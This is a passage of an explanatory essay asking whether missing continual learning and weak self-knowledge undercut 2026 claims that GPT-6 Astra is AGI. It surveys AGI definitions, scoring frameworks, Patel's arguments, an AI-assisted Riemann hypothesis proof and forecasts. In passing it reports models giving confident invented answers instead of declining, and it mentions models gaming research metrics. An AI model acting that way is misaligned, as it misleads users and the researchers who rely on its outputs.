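Returning to an earlier version is a useful last resort, but it discards whatever the model has learned correctly since then. Restoring the weights may not be enough for an agent, because notes the faulty version wrote could lead the restored one into the same mistakes. A company would have to save earlier copies of both the weights and the notes, and know when the problem began.

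According to the June essay, it is plausible that companies will keep their fastest-learning models mostly for internal use and release fixed snapshots after testing them. Customers would then use the same model that was tested, but their corrections could not take effect until the next snapshot. Meanwhile, the company's staff would be using a model that had changed since its last full test.

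## Do these gaps count against claims of general intelligence?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to this model, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The following Monday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

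Astra has both of the gaps described so far. Its weights do not change when people use it, and when it failed to answer a factual question correctly in Artificial Analysis's tests, about half the time it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Whether this counts against Brockman's and Huang's claims depends on what they meant by AGI, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

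The society, a group of researchers who have long worked on AGI, compared Astra with tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. OpenAI had reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but nobody had tried Astra on some of the other proposed tests. The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but a more capable internal model found the proof, which Astra formalised and checked.

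Astra almost completely solved ARC Prize's puzzle games when its harness preserved its state, but ARC Prize said of the model, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the games measure only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. Walsh expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to decide the question.

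### What the term has meant

Early definitions of AGI mentioned both abilities in dispute. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it as the title of a book that appeared in 2007. The book described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. This description comes close to requiring metacognition and learning, but it doesn't require the learning to last, so a model that works out an unfamiliar game within one session arguably meets it.

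Some later definitions require much less. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely put an argument together. On this view, AGI arrived several years ago, and forgetting and overconfidence are faults in a system that is already general. Joscha Bach, who helped promote the idea of AGI before companies took it up, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading, so the way models learn counts against them regardless of how much they retain.

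OpenAI's charter takes a third approach, defining AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said AGI was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with the description but added that the term matters to OpenAI because the company needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

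### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score general intelligence. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its choice of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory groups abilities such as remembering a story or spotting a pattern under a few broad headings. The paper uses ten headings and gives each 10 points, so that no single strength can dominate the total. A score of 100% means AGI.

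| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

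Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. It covers linking unrelated things, remembering the gist of stories and events, and recalling material exactly after a delay. Under one part of it, which closely resembles the case of the agent with the email handles, a system should tie a correction to the setting it came from and then apply it "consistently and unprompted over time".

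Adam Khoja, who helped to write the definition, and Laura Hiscott explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) why a long context window earns no credit here. They call relying on one a "capability contortion", in which a model's strong working memory gives a false impression of long-term memory. Using the window this way is impractical over weeks or months. ChatGPT had been saving notes about its users since 2024, so the score of zero seems to mean that this feature was either left out or judged too weak to count.

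This framework has no separate category for self-knowledge. The closest is retrieval precision, a part of memory retrieval that means recalling facts without making them up. Both models got 4 points out of 10 for retrieval, and Khoja and Hiscott attribute the missing points to hallucination. A model could therefore lose about 6 points out of 100 for very poor self-knowledge, compared with 10 for having no lasting memory.

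These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. No official score for Astra has appeared, so any figure quoted for it is a guess, though its reasoning alone would surely put it above 57%.

### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think earlier frameworks lack solid comparisons with people. Their list also has ten faculties, but learning, memory and metacognition are separate entries. The other seven are perception, generation, attention, reasoning, problem solving, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning.

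To evaluate a system, researchers first give it a wide range of tasks for each of the ten faculties. They use private questions that the system cannot have seen in training, and an outside body audits the results. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, under the same conditions and with the same access to tools. Finally, they work out what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty. These ten results make up the system's cognitive profile.

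Burnell and colleagues do not add the results for the ten faculties together. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, and they expect it to struggle with some real tasks that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions.

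So far the published profiles describe only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarcest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, a list that includes two of the three faculties that matter most here.

A frozen model's scores are hard to predict. Astra learned most of ARC Prize's games in fewer actions than the median person, so it might score well on learning, which the framework defines as acquiring knowledge or skill. Its memory score would depend on the rules of the test. Suppose the task is to recall a list of 40 words after a week. A model that starts with an empty context will recall none of them, but with a database it will recall all 40. The people in the sample should have the same tools, though, and a person with a notebook would also recall all 40.

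### How the rule decides the verdict

An imaginary system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on a tenth, lasting memory, has the same 90% average as one that scores 90% on all ten.

| Rule for calling a system AGI | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 90% | Passes | Passes |
| Average above 95% | Fails | Fails |
| At least 95% on eight of the ten | Passes | Fails |
| At least 80% on every one | Fails | Passes |

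Each of these rules has some support. Khoja and Hiscott use 95% in a forecast. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Khoja and Hiscott also remark that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which supports the last rule and seems at odds with using an average.

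The conflict is smaller than it seems, because Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI only if it scores 100%, which is impossible with a zero on any component. Their average measures progress toward that threshold. Still, a headline reporting that System X scored 90% would suggest it was nearly finished, even though it might be unable to hold most jobs for longer than a week.

A rule that requires every faculty can also be too strict. If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1 in 11. Ten out of eleven adults would then fail a test that required an above-median score on all ten, and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues don't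 use the median as a threshold for AGI, but others easily could.

### The case that the gaps are disqualifying

Dwarkesh Patel makes the most forceful version of this case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). AI companies pay for training environments in which models practise using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since people don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. If models won't soon learn this way, he argues, AGI is not close.

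At one dinner, for example, a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed why employers value people. Nobody will build a separate training pipeline for each small task, such as classifying cells on slides prepared one laboratory's way. A person can learn such a task from a few words of feedback, and a working day contains perhaps a hundred of them.

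Patel also rejects the excuse that companies are just slow to adopt new technology. Skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly. An AI that was really like a skilled worker should fit in even faster, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes.

One reply to Patel is that training a skill once and sharing it is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for what is particular to one company. But some company-specific knowledge can be put in the context. A model with good vision might learn to recognise this laboratory's macrophages from 20 labelled pictures, reloaded every morning. The example would then support Patel only if telling the cells apart takes more experience than saved pictures can convey, as it may for a pathologist with years of practice.

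Patel defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a far more demanding standard than anything Agüera y Arcas has in mind. Patel admits that the standard has moved. If he had been shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Because it could not, he concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised. This is a reasonable way to revise a belief about jobs, but it makes the claim hard to test. Patel expects to say in 2030 that continual learning has advanced a great deal but that something else is missing.

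### Replies

One reply is to judge the whole system, not the bare model. Burnell and colleagues compare a system's parts to the specialised regions of the human brain, and nobody tests a person's cortex without the hippocampus. A database that comes with the product would then count as part of the system's memory. But "Astra is AGI" would be an incomplete claim until someone specified the system, because Astra's score on ARC Prize's games differed by more than 35 points between two harnesses. Judging the whole system also does less to address the gap in learning than the gap in memory. Transformer compares Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Even if the tattoos count as part of his memory, he still has to work out what they mean each time he reads them.

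A commenter on Patel's essay defines the system even more broadly, as the whole collection of agents plus the process that trains them. Such a collective might notice that it lacks a skill, build practice environments and train its next version. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, it would learn ten times as fast in calendar time if 10,000 copies gathered that experience at once. The commenter concedes that this fails for one-off tasks, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. The same limit applies on a much smaller scale to writing meeting briefs for one user, because thousands of copies could learn what most people like in a brief, but only one of them has dealt with this particular client.

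The next reply is to judge models by their results. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes that a permanent lack of continual learning "would not stop them from having a transformational impact". That is very plausible, but it settles little about generality, since electricity also transformed the world. Under OpenAI's definition, the gaps would matter only to the extent that they affected models' work. Patel (2026) thinks they still do, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. In late November he called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

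Finally, people have these faults too. Most people are overconfident on hard questions, so poor calibration counts against models only if theirs is worse. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott judged that it was slightly worse. They wrote that GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models came close to human rates without matching them. The evidence that people are better at noticing when they have done badly is stronger, but it comes from studies of older models. The case for denying that current models have general intelligence because of poor self-knowledge is therefore weak, mainly because nobody has given them and a proper sample of adults the same tests.

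The gap in lasting memory, by contrast, is large and obvious. The usual answer is that amnesia does not take away intelligence. The patient H.M. still scored above average on an intelligence test after an operation destroyed his memory for new events. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, he would have lost most of the 10 points for storage, much as a blind person would lose the points for visual processing. So a score below 100% shows that someone lacks part of the usual human range of abilities, but it cannot show that they lack general intelligence.

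This helps Brockman and Huang only if "general intelligence" refers to the quality of a system's thinking. If it means the ability to replace a person in whatever they do, H.M.'s case supports the other side, because he could not live without other people's care. Much of the dispute about Astra comes from using the same term for both meanings.

### What the Riemann hypothesis tested

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another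 Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard library, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

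This is strong evidence against any claim that a system needs human-like memory to do work of the highest intellectual difficulty. Even at ten tokens a line, the proof would be 170 million tokens long, about 85 times the size of a two-million-token context window, so no model could have held all of it in context at once. The project succeeded with files, repeated sessions and a person in charge, without a model that learned from each day's work as a graduate student would.

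Both gaps also do unusually little harm in mathematics. The problem does not change from week to week, and the background knowledge is in books that the model has already read. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the lemma is saved to a file, and the model can use it in a later session without remembering how it was proved. Lean also does much of the monitoring that a model does badly. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a lemma on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, and Lean will identify the correct proof. Without a checker, the user would have about five correct proofs among the 500 and would have to rely on the model's confidence to find them.

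It is unclear how much of the continuity came from a person. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's large release of results in October, most of which took a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the work, starting with a simpler case and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial. Alpöge remembered what had failed in earlier months, while Claude did so only when something put it back into the context. The single-prompt results needed no such help, but lasting memory also had no role in them.

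This evidence still mostly doesn't cover work that has no checker. Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. No proof checker can verify a wedding plan, and the planner has to remember details for months, such as which two guests must not sit together.

### Forecasts and changes of mind

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". He mentioned training models specifically to learn within their context, perhaps while also updating their weights. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a few weeks of 2026 left, agents keep better notes and harnesses preserve more of their work, but no widely used assistant updates its weights to learn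 lasting skills from each user. Douglas's forecast looks premature unless better notes count as a satisfying solution.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap under the definition except memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This is also a forecast about continual learning, because a model that loses fewer than 5 points in total must have earned more than half of the 10 points for memory storage.

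Patel was more pessimistic at the end of 2025. He thought a company would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without the basic learning abilities of a child would discover how to build AGI.

By November 2026 Patel had largely reversed that last judgment because of progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Asking a good question may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this. Patel replies that AI research needs this skill less, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a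 change makes models better, and it can measure that. He also cites the evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed in a year, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He has changed his estimate of how long the gap will last, because he now expects narrow systems that are good at AI research to close it. People who cite his change of mind as evidence that continual learning never mattered have misread it.

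This is a weak point in the new argument. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model cannot game. Patel answered with examples of good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. Both give results quickly, but testing whether an agent is better at its job after six months takes six months, unless researchers can find a faster substitute that predicts the result. Automated researchers could run thousands of these tests in parallel, but that would not shorten any of them.

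Others doubt that faster research will change what models are. Nathan Lambert had argued that scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years and that experiments will become much easier, but he does not expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature".

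The forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree more about dates than about what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A system could do both without remembering anything from the previous day.
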